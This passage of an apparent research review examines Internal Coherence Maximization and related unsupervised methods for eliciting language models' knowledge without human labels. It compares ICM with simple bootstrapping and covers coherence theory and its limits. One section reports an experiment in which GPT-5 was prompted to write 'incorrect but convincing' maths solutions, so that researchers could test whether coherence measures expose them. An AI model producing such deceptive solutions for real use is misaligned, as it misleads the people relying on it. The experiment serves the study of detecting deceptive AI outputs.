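The 2025 version reported that ICM clearly outperformed human supervision. Starting with data used to train the publicly released Claude models, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku. They then used that reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, and a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the ICM assistant's responses higher in direct comparisons with the human-supervised assistant's.

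The abstract in the forum post by Wen and colleagues says that both the reward model and the assistant outperform their human-supervised counterparts. The revised abstract claims only that the assistant matches its counterpart on average, and mentions the assistant's lower scores on mathematics and coding. An appendix reports that the Sonnet reward model performs worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

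The revision doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. ICM still did slightly better with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 5,000 pairs, so its earlier advantage may have depended on using a weaker model. But the labeling algorithm and the judge changed along with the model, and any of these could have affected the outcome. The assistant's evaluation also changed from choosing directly between two responses to scoring each separately. The newer claim is safer to rely on because it comes from a stronger model and a variant of ICM designed for this kind of data.

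The evidence is much weaker for codelion's claim to beat human supervision, made in *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization*, an unreviewed community article from August 2025. For each of 8,792 GSM8K problems, codelion generated eight solutions, had ICM label them True or False, and paired solutions labeled True with ones labeled False. Direct preference optimization on 15,432 such pairs raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-0.6B model from 63.2 to 66.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The comparison method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reached 64.2 percent, a difference of nine problems.

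GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The article describes it as a method based on human preferences, but developers often use it with automatic checks, so beating it doesn't by itself mean beating human labels. The trained Qwen model's score also fell on two other tests, from 12.2 to 8.4 on Arena Hard, a test of general ability, and from 10.0 to 6.67 on a set of competition problems, although the article describes performance there as "preserved".

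Google's Gemma3-1B, trained on preferences obtained with the Qwen model, improved from 41.0 to 45.6 percent on MATH-500. Its reported score on Arena Hard fell from 84.4 to 7.0, a drop so large that one of the figures is probably a mistake.

### Written principles and human checks

An assistant trained this way gets its values from the pretrained model's interpretation of the words "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". To give people more control, Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from 2022 in which a model judges responses against a written list of principles called a constitution. People would write the constitution, and ICM would label which of two responses follows it more accurately. A reward model trained on those labels would then guide reinforcement learning, as in the Sonnet experiment.

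Wen and colleagues write in their forum post that this combination "may eventually enable us to align superhuman models". For now it is a proposal, and the Sonnet experiment is a limited test of it, with a single sentence in place of a constitution. The experiment doesn't show whether ICM can follow principles that differ from the model's own preferences. That would be a harder test, because ICM finds only concepts that are salient to the model. ICM should easily apply a principle that matches a common idea of politeness, but it could do as badly on an unusual company policy as it did on the private taste for poems about the sun.

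Principles can also conflict. Suppose a user asks whether their weak business plan is any good. A blunt answer is more honest, but a gentle one may seem less harmful, and a constitution that includes both honesty and harmlessness doesn't determine which is better. ICM would still assign a label, and because it favors coherent labels, it would tend to resolve similar cases the same way. An assistant trained on these labels would then follow a consistent policy that no person had chosen.

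Mahbub and colleagues start from the same problem, citing earlier work showing that there are no proven methods for putting general principles into practice and that conflicts between principles can't be settled in the abstract. They also note that constitutional AI needed a few worked examples to make its principles usable. They suggest specifying values through concrete labeled examples, with ICM supplying most of the labels. A single constitution can't represent groups with different values, so each group would have its own set of examples.

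People would label the few questions on which the model is least certain, as in the test on Nigeria. The search already identifies these questions, because a label that the model predicts poorly from the other labels indicates a gap or a conflict in its picture of the group's values. With a constitution, the same measure could find cases where the principles conflict, and people could decide those cases. In the business-plan example, a few such decisions might settle how blunt the assistant should be.

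However, checking only uncertain labels would miss confident misreadings. If a model takes "harmless" to mean that refusing is always better, its labels will be easy to predict from one another, so none will look uncertain. People would also have to review a random sample of the confident labels to catch such errors.

Wen and colleagues agree that people must confirm that the model interprets the constitution as intended, and suggest using scalable oversight, a family of techniques that help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having another model point out flaws in an answer. This check brings back some of the dependence on human judgment that ICM was meant to remove, though the task is easier. Reviewers would need to judge whether the model has understood a principle, which may take far fewer examples than labeling a training set, and they could choose examples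 simple enough for a person to evaluate. Such a review can't show whether a model that applies a principle correctly in simple cases also does so in cases beyond human judgment.

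## Which parts of the method produce the accuracy

ICM combines several techniques, and any of them could be responsible for its accuracy. It starts from a few randomly labeled examples, adds the model's own predictions to them, repairs contradictions and scores the whole set for mutual predictability. The ICM paper attributes the accuracy mainly to mutual predictability, but a later study achieved most of the same accuracy without calculating that score.

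### The tests in the ICM paper

In many-shot prompts, ICM's labels always did substantially better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues made this comparison to test another explanation for their results, that pretrained models might tolerate wrong labels so well on these benchmarks that any mostly correct set would match golden labels.

This is a little surprising, because random errors in training labels usually do less harm than systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel out, while a classifier learns the systematic ones. ICM's errors are presumably systematic, since they come from the model's own judgment. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's understanding of the task. A base model uses the examples in a prompt partly to infer what the labels mean. A wrong label doesn't interfere with this if the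 model would have given the same label, but an obvious falsehood labeled True suggests that the labels may not be about truth at all.

However, this test can't show that mutual predictability is the cause. Any labels the model predicted itself would tend to fit its understanding, even if a much simpler procedure produced them. Comparing ICM with simpler self-labeling at equal accuracy would have separated the two explanations.

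Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without logical consistency. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search rarely gave every example the same label. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. They report that removing consistency often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but makes results vary more between runs, because more runs end with all the labels the same. From this they conclude that mutual predictability is the most important term in the score.

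This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, someone without golden labels can't identify the best run, and a collapsed run may even have the highest score, so a method that almost always collapses on Alpaca is not much use there. Second, the argument credits mutual predictability by elimination, but ICM without consistency also keeps its random starting examples and still builds on its own predictions. Wen and colleagues report no test that keeps those two features and removes mutual predictability.

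### Simple methods built from ICM's ingredients

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues ran tests of that kind. They listed five ingredients that could explain ICM's accuracy: examples in the prompt, even randomly labeled ones; bootstrapping, which uses the predictions from one round as prompt examples in the next; labeling the most confident examples first; logical consistency; and mutual predictability. They then built simple methods from the first four and tested them on the same datasets, with the same Llama models and similar settings.

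The simplest approach, random-label prompting, draws a few training examples, labels half of them True and half False at random, and puts them before the test question. The model's probabilities for True and False then determine the answer. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy within a point of prompting with golden labels. Four examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

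Bootstrapping begins with zero-shot predictions on a random part of the training set. Eight of these examples, four that the model labeled True and four False, form a prompt for labeling a different part of the training set. The final prompt takes its 128 examples from these new predictions. TruthfulQA accuracy moved closer to the golden result with each round, while GSM8K accuracy took two rounds to improve much. Further rounds or longer final prompts added at most a point or two, and starting from random labels instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference.

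Drawing equal numbers of True and False examples also protects against degenerate labelings, because the prompt can't fill up with examples labeled True. ICM has no such rule. The protection depends on both labels being common, though. If nearly every claim in a dataset were true, many of the examples labeled False would be the model's mistakes, but examples labeled False would still make up half of the prompt.

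A variant of bootstrapping keeps only the most confident predictions, 64 True and 64 False out of 512, to imitate how ICM accepts easy examples early and leaves doubtful ones for later. The most confident quarter of the zero-shot predictions was much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca, so after one round the variant helped on TruthfulQA and made little difference on the other two. With more rounds, it was hardly better than ordinary bootstrapping. This is some evidence that labeling easy examples first doesn't explain much of ICM's accuracy, although a fixed cutoff only crudely imitates a search that adds one label at a time.

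The consistency methods use a truth score, which is positive when the model favors True over False. Suppose a GSM8K problem has four candidate solutions with these invented scores:

| Final answer | Truth score | Label without the rule | Label with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | True | True |
| 5 | −0.3 | False | True |
| 7 | 0.9 | True | False |
| 12 | −1.5 | False | False |

The rule labels the highest-scoring solution True, along with any other solution that has the same final answer, and labels the rest False. If no score is above zero, it labels every solution to the problem False. In the table, the rule changes two labels, and both changes are correct if the answer is 5.

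For Alpaca, the rule compares the scores of the two mirrored claims in a pair and labels the higher-scoring one True. This can reveal an ability to rank responses that zero-shot accuracy hides completely. If the model gives "A is better" a score of 1.4 and "B is better" a score of 1.1, its zero-shot labels are both True, and exactly one is correct. A model that labeled both claims True in every pair would have an accuracy of 50 percent, however well its scores ranked the responses. Picking the higher score removes the general bias toward True and keeps the ranking. This bias could partly explain the near-chance zero-shot accuracy that Wen and colleagues report for Alpaca.

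Shrivastava and colleagues applied consistency to the training labels, either between rounds of bootstrapping or before fine-tuning. They didn't apply it to the test answers, because a real user may have only one candidate answer to judge. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions after making them consistent was enough to almost match golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

The method under test labeled 512 training examples at a time. The model was fine-tuned on each batch, and the updated model then helped label the next one. After three passes through the training set, the model answered the test questions with no examples in the prompt.

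### How much of the gap each method recovers

Shrivastava and colleagues report the results as the share of a gap that each method recovers. If $A_{\text{zero}}$ is zero-shot accuracy, $A_{\text{golden}}$ is accuracy with golden labels and $A$ is the accuracy of the method, the share is

$$R = \frac{A - A_{\text{zero}}}{A_{\text{golden}} - A_{\text{zero}}}$$

On GSM8K, accuracy was about 51 percent with zero-shot prompts, about 61 percent with four randomly labeled examples, and about 68 percent with 16 golden labels. Random labels therefore recovered about 10 of the 17 points between zero-shot and golden-label accuracy, or about 59 percent of the gap. The published shares differ slightly because they use two random examples and a longer golden prompt.

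| Method | Gap recovered with prompting | Gap recovered with iterative fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label prompts | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the random labels appear only in the prompts that produce the training labels. The model trains on its own predictions, so the labels it learns from are much better than random.

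The ranges cover different datasets and can't include the blog-authorship task, because random labels lowered accuracy there, which would make the share negative. A single round of bootstrapping still matched golden labels on that task. But Shrivastava and colleagues measured a gap of only about 3 points between zero-shot and golden accuracy, so one point of accuracy changes the share by a third.

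By the same formula, ICM's published results recover about 96 percent of the gap on GSM8K and 97 percent on TruthfulQA, in the same range as consistent bootstrapping. The comparison is rough because the prompt formats differ. On Alpaca, ICM's share would be about 116 percent, since it beat the human labels used as the ceiling. Consistent bootstrapping never recovered more than 99 percent after fine-tuning, so Alpaca is the only dataset on which ICM appears to do better. However, the official code failed to reproduce the published Alpaca result.

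*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tests bootstrapping instead of ICM. It describes bootstrapping as producing similarly accurate labels with much less compute. That description relies on the January study, so it isn't an independent comparison.

### Why random labels help

A random label contains no information about the correct answer, so the examples must help in some other way. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had already found this effect in earlier models. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. In a smaller test, prompts in which every label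 was wrong still did better than prompts with no examples.

They then changed other parts of the prompt to find out what the examples contributed. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and the format that pairs a text with its label. Without them, a base model might continue a claim in many other ways. Wen and colleagues cite this work to support their choice to start ICM with eight random labels.

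Correct labels still matter on some tasks. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. But on GSM8K, accuracy with random labels never exceeded about 61 percent, while accuracy with golden labels kept rising up to 16 examples. The model must therefore have been using the labels to some extent. Bootstrapping closes much of this gap by supplying mostly correct labels.

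The authorship task probably differs because the model needed less help with it. If the model already understood the task and could answer correctly about 75 percent of the time, it could learn little from the examples, and their random labels could only mislead it.

### Whether mutual predictability does any work

Mutual predictability may still matter even though simple methods do nearly as well as ICM without calculating it. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping can raise it indirectly, because the model chooses each new label in light of existing ones.

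If the current label of an example has a probability of 0.3 given the other labels, bootstrapping replaces it with the alternative, which has a probability of 0.7. The example's own term in the mutual predictability score rises from $\log 0.3 = -1.20$ to $\log 0.7 = -0.36$. The new label may also make the other labels easier or harder to predict, but bootstrapping doesn't account for this. ICM also proposes the more probable label, but it recalculates the whole score before deciding whether to keep the change.

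The compute-intensive recalculation seems to add little on the study's datasets. Consistent bootstrapping leaves at most 17 percent of the gap to golden labels unclosed with prompting and 9 percent after fine-tuning. A better search could close the rest, but it would have to outperform golden labels to gain more. The general idea behind mutual predictability, that labels should make sense together, may still explain why both methods work.

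Qiu and colleagues make the connection more precise for a simple form of bootstrapping, in which the model labels examples one at a time and adds each labeled example to the prompt for the next. The chance of producing a particular set of labels is the product of the probabilities at each step, which is the set's joint probability $J$. Labels that fit together well have a high $J$, so the procedure produces them more often.

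Some procedures produce each set of labels with a probability proportional to $J^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a set with four times the joint probability of another appears four times as often. At $\beta = 5$, it appears $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as often, so the procedure almost always produces the more coherent of the two. Qiu and colleagues prove that simple bootstrapping approximates such a procedure when $\beta$ is close to 1, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $|\beta - 1|$. Bootstrapping therefore favors coherent labels, whereas ICM tries to find the most coherent set.

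The proof doesn't exactly cover the January experiments. Shrivastava and colleagues labeled training examples in rounds, with only 8 earlier predictions in each prompt, or 32 in the last round before fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's predictions, and joint probability is not quite the same as mutual predictability. Still, the result makes it plausible that the two methods improve accuracy for the same reason. A more direct test would be to measure the mutual predictability of bootstrapped labels in each round and check whether accuracy rises with it.

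Shrivastava and colleagues modeled a probe on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as contrast-consistent search (CCS). This also suggests that the specific score may not matter much. But both probes often came close to the supervised ceiling, so the datasets were probably too easy to reveal much difference. CCS did far worse in the ICM paper, where its accuracy was 67 percent on GSM8K, 63 percent on TruthfulQA and 53 percent on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across layers and both possible orientations. Mutual predictability could still have an advantage on harder tasks like these.

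### Larger training sets and the limits of elicitation

The simple methods match golden labels only when the training set is small. On the sets of about 30,000 examples, golden labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the simple methods added little or nothing. With some of them, accuracy fell to 50 to 55 percent within one or two passes through the data.

The collapse may result more from the number of self-labeling rounds than from the amount of data. At 512 examples per round, a training set of 2,048 takes four rounds per pass, while 30,000 examples take about 59. Each round trains the model on its own predictions, so small biases have many more chances to build up. The collapse disappeared when Shrivastava and colleagues generated all the labels once and kept them fixed during training, which fits this explanation. But even with fixed labels, the consistent versions of random-label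 prompting and bootstrapping did not benefit from the larger dataset.

Qiu and colleagues saw a similar decline in a smaller experiment, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K questions with its own earlier answers in the prompt. In the best setting, accuracy started at 25 percent, reached an average peak of 46 percent, usually around the halfway point, and ended at 36 percent after 40 rounds. Part of the difference between 46 and 36 is luck, because the peak is the best of many noisy rounds. In preliminary runs, the procedure sometimes collapsed, so the team mixed in answers based on the original prompt to stabilize it.

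Shrivastava and colleagues explain the gain from golden labels by distinguishing eliciting from teaching. Random-label prompts clearly elicit, because random labels can't teach the model which claims are true. Any accuracy they add must come from something the model could already do. But thirty thousand correct labels contain a lot of new information and could well teach the model something it didn't know.

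Elicitation and teaching are difficult to tell apart from accuracy alone. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors (2026)* notes that an ability the model has but doesn't show can look exactly like one it lacks, since zero-shot accuracy may be the same in both cases. More data can also improve accuracy in both cases, but the amount needed should differ, because a latent ability may need very little. By that standard, the 10-point gain on GSM8K from four random labels looks like elicitation, while the 10-point gain from about 28,000 additional golden labels looks more like teaching.

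However, training on golden labels may have raised accuracy without improving the model's judgment of mathematics or helpfulness. With enough examples, a model can also learn the habits of whoever set the labels, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K or the human raters on Alpaca, and its test accuracy will rise if the test labels reflect the same habits. An unsupervised method would not get this gain, so it could score lower even if it were just as good at the task.

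ICM itself may or may not have the same limit. Testing it on 30,000 examples in batches of 256 would take about 117 searches, each lasting hours with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching fewer than 3,000 golden labels on Alpaca or GSM8K "is not a very high bar", and that the field needs harder datasets, such as ones where common human beliefs are salient and wrong. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues worried that developers would respond to such datasets with the smallest fix that worked. Developers might train on 30,000 examples, a tenth of them about not exploiting human weaknesses, and declare the problem solved because the model passed the latest benchmark 90 percent of the time. One of the researchers replied that even a minimal fix would be exciting if it worked that well on a range of realistic stress tests, including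 new ones built by other people, and didn't depend on differences between the tests and real use.

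## Why coherent labels might be correct ones

ICM selects labels that fit together, but that alone is no reason to think they are true. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a paper on models that train on their own output, notes that such training cannot create information the model lacks, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of the information it already has. The paper attributes the gain to models often being better at checking an answer than at producing one. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute it to considering the answers to many questions together. A model may get a question wrong on its own and still assign the correct answers to many questions a higher joint probability than any other set of answers. They call the search for the jointly most probable set "coherence optimization".

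### Coherence and mutual predictability

The coherence of a set of answers is the log probability that the model gives to all of them, taken one after another:

$$\chi(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P_\theta\big(y_n \mid x_n,\; (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big)$$

The mutual predictability score of Wen and colleagues is the same sum as coherence, except that each prediction uses all the other labeled examples instead of only the earlier ones. The model predicts the first answer in the coherence sum with no examples and the last with all the others. Coherence takes less compute because a language model reads from left to right, so one run over the whole list gives every term. Both scores are in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

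Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with two questions, which sauce someone puts on burgers and which one they dip fries in. The joint probabilities are:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to each question on its own, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayo on both foods is the most likely pair of answers, at 0.30, compared with 0.175 for mustard on one and ketchup on the other. Coherence is therefore −1.74 bits for the mayo pair and −2.51 bits for mustard with ketchup. Mutual predictability is also higher for the mayo pair, at 0 bits against −2, because mayo on one food makes mayo on the other certain, while mustard on one gives ketchup on the other a probability of only 0.5.

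The mayo pair is more likely to be entirely right, but if people's tastes follow the table, it gets 30 percent of answers right on average, while the mustard and ketchup pair gets 35 percent. Benchmarks score each question separately, and Qiu and colleagues define accuracy the same way. Maximizing coherence therefore doesn't always maximize accuracy, even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

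The two scores agree in the sauce example, but they can also disagree. In an invented example that is not from the paper, two claims always have the same label, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to both being True and 0.1 to both being False.

| Labels | Joint probability | Coherence (bits) | Mutual predictability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both True | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Both False | 0.1 | −3.32 | 0 |

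Each label determines the other, so every probability in the mutual predictability score is 1. The model assigns one labeling nine times the probability of the other, but this difference appears only when it predicts a label without having seen any, a prediction that mutual predictability never includes. ICM's score can therefore fail to show which of two coherent labelings is more likely.

The exact tie depends on the labels always matching. If the two mixed labelings each have probability 0.01 and the matching ones have 0.89 and 0.09, mutual predictability again ranks the matching ones in the right order, but by only 0.27 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for coherence.

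The same problem arises in larger sets, where inverted labels can score almost as well as correct ones on mutual predictability. Coherence also includes the first few labels, where the model still has to rely on its ordinary sense of "True". Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence and mutual predictability nearly agree on large sets, because further examples hardly change the predictions once the model has seen enough. The difference is then small relative to the total score, but a few bits can still decide between two labelings that are otherwise tied.

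### Gibbs sampling and the order of the answers

A set of answers has a single coherence value only if their order doesn't matter. For two answers $a$ and $b$, this requires the chain rule:

$$P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)$$

True probabilities always satisfy this rule, but a language model's may not, because the model calculates the two sides from different prompts. Suppose it gives $a$ a probability of 0.6, and $b$ a probability of 0.5 once $a$ is in the prompt. In the other order, it gives $b$ 0.4, and $a$ 0.9 once $b$ is in the prompt. The joint probability is 0.30 in the first order and 0.36 in the second. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since the order of the training examples affects the final weights.

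Qiu and colleagues argue that the rule is a reasonable approximation in both cases because prompting and training roughly resemble Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities in light of evidence. They say nobody has yet put a formal limit on the error. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) gives some reason for caution. If a Bayesian learner predicts heads with 70 percent probability and then adds its own simulated coin tosses to the evidence, its prediction should stay at 70 percent on average. The language models in that study met this condition over short sequences but drifted over longer ones. ICM's prompts can hold more than a hundred examples, and the approximation may be worst for these long prompts, where ICM depends on it most.

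Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to find coherent answers. The procedure repeatedly picks a question at random, removes its answer, shows the model all the other answers and draws a new one from the model's probabilities. Over a long enough run, each complete set of answers appears in proportion to its joint probability raised to a power $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ concentrates the results on the most coherent sets. Debate between two copies of a model can be described the same way, with only two "questions", the case for a claim and the case against it.

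If the chain rule holds, the changed label can go last in the order, so all the earlier terms stay the same. Replacing a label that has probability 0.3 with an alternative that has probability 0.7 then raises the coherence of the whole set by $\log_2(0.7/0.3)$, or 1.22 bits. Because ICM always proposes the more probable label, any change it proposes to an existing label already increases coherence, and recalculating mutual predictability can only make ICM reject it. This may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues got similar accuracy from bootstrapping without the recalculation.

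Gibbs sampling can still get stuck. Suppose we change the four zeros in the sauce table to 0.01 and the four entries of 0.175 to 0.165. If the sampler starts from mustard and ketchup, a new draw for the burger gives mayo about 3 percent of the time. At $\beta = 5$, it gives mayo less than once in two million draws, although mayo with both is the most coherent pair. Qiu and colleagues accept that reaching the best set could take impractically long. They also say that the method finds good answers when the chain rule holds only approximately, but their convergence proof uses the rule, so the evidence for this claim is experimental.

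### Coherence as description length

The negative of the coherence is the number of bits needed to write the labels down, using a code that gives shorter strings to more probable labels. A thousand True-or-False labels without any pattern take 1,000 bits. If the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, they take about 152. When the labels take few bits, regularities the model has already learned account for most of them, and the difference between true and false claims could be one of those regularities.

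However, the shortest description may be useless. If every label is True and the model soon predicts True with a probability of 0.99, a thousand labels take about 15 bits. The theory avoids this with a sample of $m$ questions whose correct answers are known. It selects the set of answers that does best on those questions after subtracting a penalty for length. The penalty helps because there are relatively few short descriptions, so a short one is unlikely to match the known answers by luck. If $L$ is the description length in bits, then with probability $1-\delta$ the difference between a set's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the known answers is at most

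$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

At 95 percent confidence, the limit for the 152-bit labels with $m = 1{,}000$ is about 39 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 15,500 known answers. The all-True labeling has a tighter limit of 13 points, but if half the claims are false, checking it against the known answers will reveal the errors. The formula provides no guarantee without known answers.

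In Theorem 5.5, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best distribution for computing description length is the one closest to the distribution that produces the correct answers. Distance here is the number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code built for the other. They treat a pretrained model as the closest distribution available. Given a labeled sample and such a model, this choice has the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy of any method that penalizes description length, at least asymptotically. A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply higher accuracy, since a method that guarantees 60 percent might reach 65 percent while one that guarantees 50 percent reaches 80 percent.

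The theorem doesn't prove that ICM's labels are accurate, because ICM has no labeled sample, maximizes mutual predictability instead of coherence, and may not find the best set of labels. Qiu and colleagues respond to the lack of labels by arguing that the large amount of text used in pretraining serves as supervision. This is plausible informally, but bounds of this kind normally require the model's probabilities to be fixed without looking at the known answers, so it isn't clear that the same text can supply both.

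They offer a conjecture to fill this gap. Maximizing coherence alone, with a pretrained model and no labels, should be equivalent to the version with known answers if the number of unlabeled questions $n$ is right. Their argument gives roughly

$$n \approx \frac{c^2}{4r}\, m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pretraining examples that resemble the task, $r$ is the average number of bits per unlabeled answer, and $c$ is the average number of bits per pretraining example divided by the error rate on those examples. With invented values of 10,000 relevant examples, half a bit per answer in both groups and a 10 percent error rate, $c$ is 5 and $n$ is 125,000. That is far more than ICM can fit in a prompt, and Qiu and colleagues also expect the ideal number to exceed what prompting methods use. But the formula comes from a heuristic argument that assumes, among other things, that log probability rises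 in proportion to accuracy, and nobody knows $m$ for a real model.

### Evidence from experiments

In the GSM8K experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 24.9 percent to an average peak of 45.9 percent, then fell to 35.6 percent. The experiment used a variant of Gibbs sampling that answers many questions at once. A rerun gave clearer evidence of a lasting gain. It added 200 questions that never appeared in the prompt, and accuracy on them rose from about 30 to about 40 percent. On the questions used for sampling, the rerun ended at 44.9 percent, nine points higher than the main experiment with the same settings. Random variation over 100 runs is much too small to explain that difference. Meta reports 44.4 percent for this model with a different prompt, so the procedure may largely have restored accuracy that a weaker prompt had hidden, which would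 still be successful elicitation.

It is less clear that coherence caused the gain. In each round, the model answered some questions again while the prompt held its earlier answers to the rest. Qiu and colleagues explain that this comes close to true Gibbs sampling when the prompt holds nearly all the answers. But the main experiment worked best when the prompt held only 25 of the 100 answers, and worst when it held 85. The smaller prompt also allowed more revisions, about 3,000 over the whole run compared with 600. On the held-out questions, all the settings ended within about two points of one another. Qiu and colleagues call a comparison with other ways of penalizing complexity the most important next step, but the paper does not include one.

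In another experiment, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A tiny judge model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time. The order reversed when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group supported one another:

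$$\text{PMI} = \chi(D) - \sum_{n} \log_2 P_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the coherence of the group minus the log probabilities of its solutions taken separately. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deceptive solutions fit badly with related solutions because they have to avoid true statements that would expose them. However, the result supports PMI more directly than coherence. Coherence includes the separate log probabilities, which were higher for deceptive solutions, so it could be higher for either deceptive or honest ones. ICM doesn't subtract the separate probabilities either. The researchers also caution that solutions from a model told to deceive may differ from deception that arises naturally.

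They also compared base models, chat models and models trained for reasoning as the source of the probabilities. They used each type to score the coherence of eight well-known models' answers to open-ended research questions, then checked whether the scores matched those models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote on answers. As the scoring models got larger, the match improved most for base models and least for chat models. This fits ICM's use of base models, but eight models is a small sample, and user votes measure popularity rather than truth.

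### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues found that text sometimes became unnatural after many rounds of Gibbs sampling. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose a setup that showed the effect clearly, and that two others showed it more weakly. The answers became more alike, but in a style that came from a quarter of the questions and suited the rest badly.

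In theory, optimizing coherence can go too far in two ways. First, the model's probabilities may differ slightly from what people want, for instance by giving too little weight to readability. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, but heavy optimization could remove readability altogether. Second, the unlabeled questions may cover a narrow subject that was rare in pretraining, in which case there is no limit to how much accuracy could fall. ICM is meant for tasks beyond human ability, and pretraining text could easily contain little about such tasks.

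The suggested remedies are to stop earlier, use fewer questions or lower $\beta$. Choosing how far to go requires checking when accuracy or readability starts to fall. Checking accuracy requires known answers, which is also why Shrivastava and colleagues could not stop ICM at its peak.

### Coherent falsehoods

Conspiracy theories can be coherent, so a method that rewards coherence might settle on one. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model has learned a lot about the world, and a theory that contradicts this knowledge will have a low joint probability. They expect models that reason better to notice less obvious contradictions as well. As a historical parallel, they cite the moral defense of slavery, which people came to see as inconsistent with universal human rights. But in their account, the inconsistency emerged as new ideas and observations arrived. ICM works on a fixed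 set of examples, so it receives no new information that could reveal a coherent labeling to be false.

They accept that the reply works only if the truth is more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model, though the model doesn't have to be right about every question. Otherwise, the method may settle on a coherent falsehood. Even this condition seems too weak when there are no labels. If the average set takes 150 bits, the truth takes 100 and a conspiracy theory takes 80, the truth meets the condition, but coherence optimization still chooses the conspiracy theory.

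Experiments can partly test whether pretraining favors truth over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or a single false rule applied throughout. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50 percent share.

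| Wrong solutions in the training data | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

The models had a mild preference for the truth over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. The larger models used a different architecture and dataset, so the columns don't show a trend with size. On the 86-million-parameter model's dataset, smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. These results also suggest that GPT-5's deceptive solutions in the deception experiment may have fitted together badly because each contained a different mistake, and that solutions relying on the same false method might have passed.

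Krestnikov's results don't confirm that compression explains the preference, either. If compression explained it, models should favor the truth more strongly when the false rule takes longer to describe. But when the false rule needed 64 constants instead of one, the correct share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. The models also favored the truth over the one-constant rule even though that rule was consistent, which is an exception to the general pattern.

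These models are tiny, and little else in their training data contradicted the false rules. Real pretraining text connects facts in many more ways, so the reply by Qiu and colleagues is more convincing for a falsehood that conflicts with a lot of well-documented knowledge than for an isolated one. The reply is weakest for popular mistakes. When 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov found that the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent that rose to 90 percent.

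## When the method finds the wrong labels

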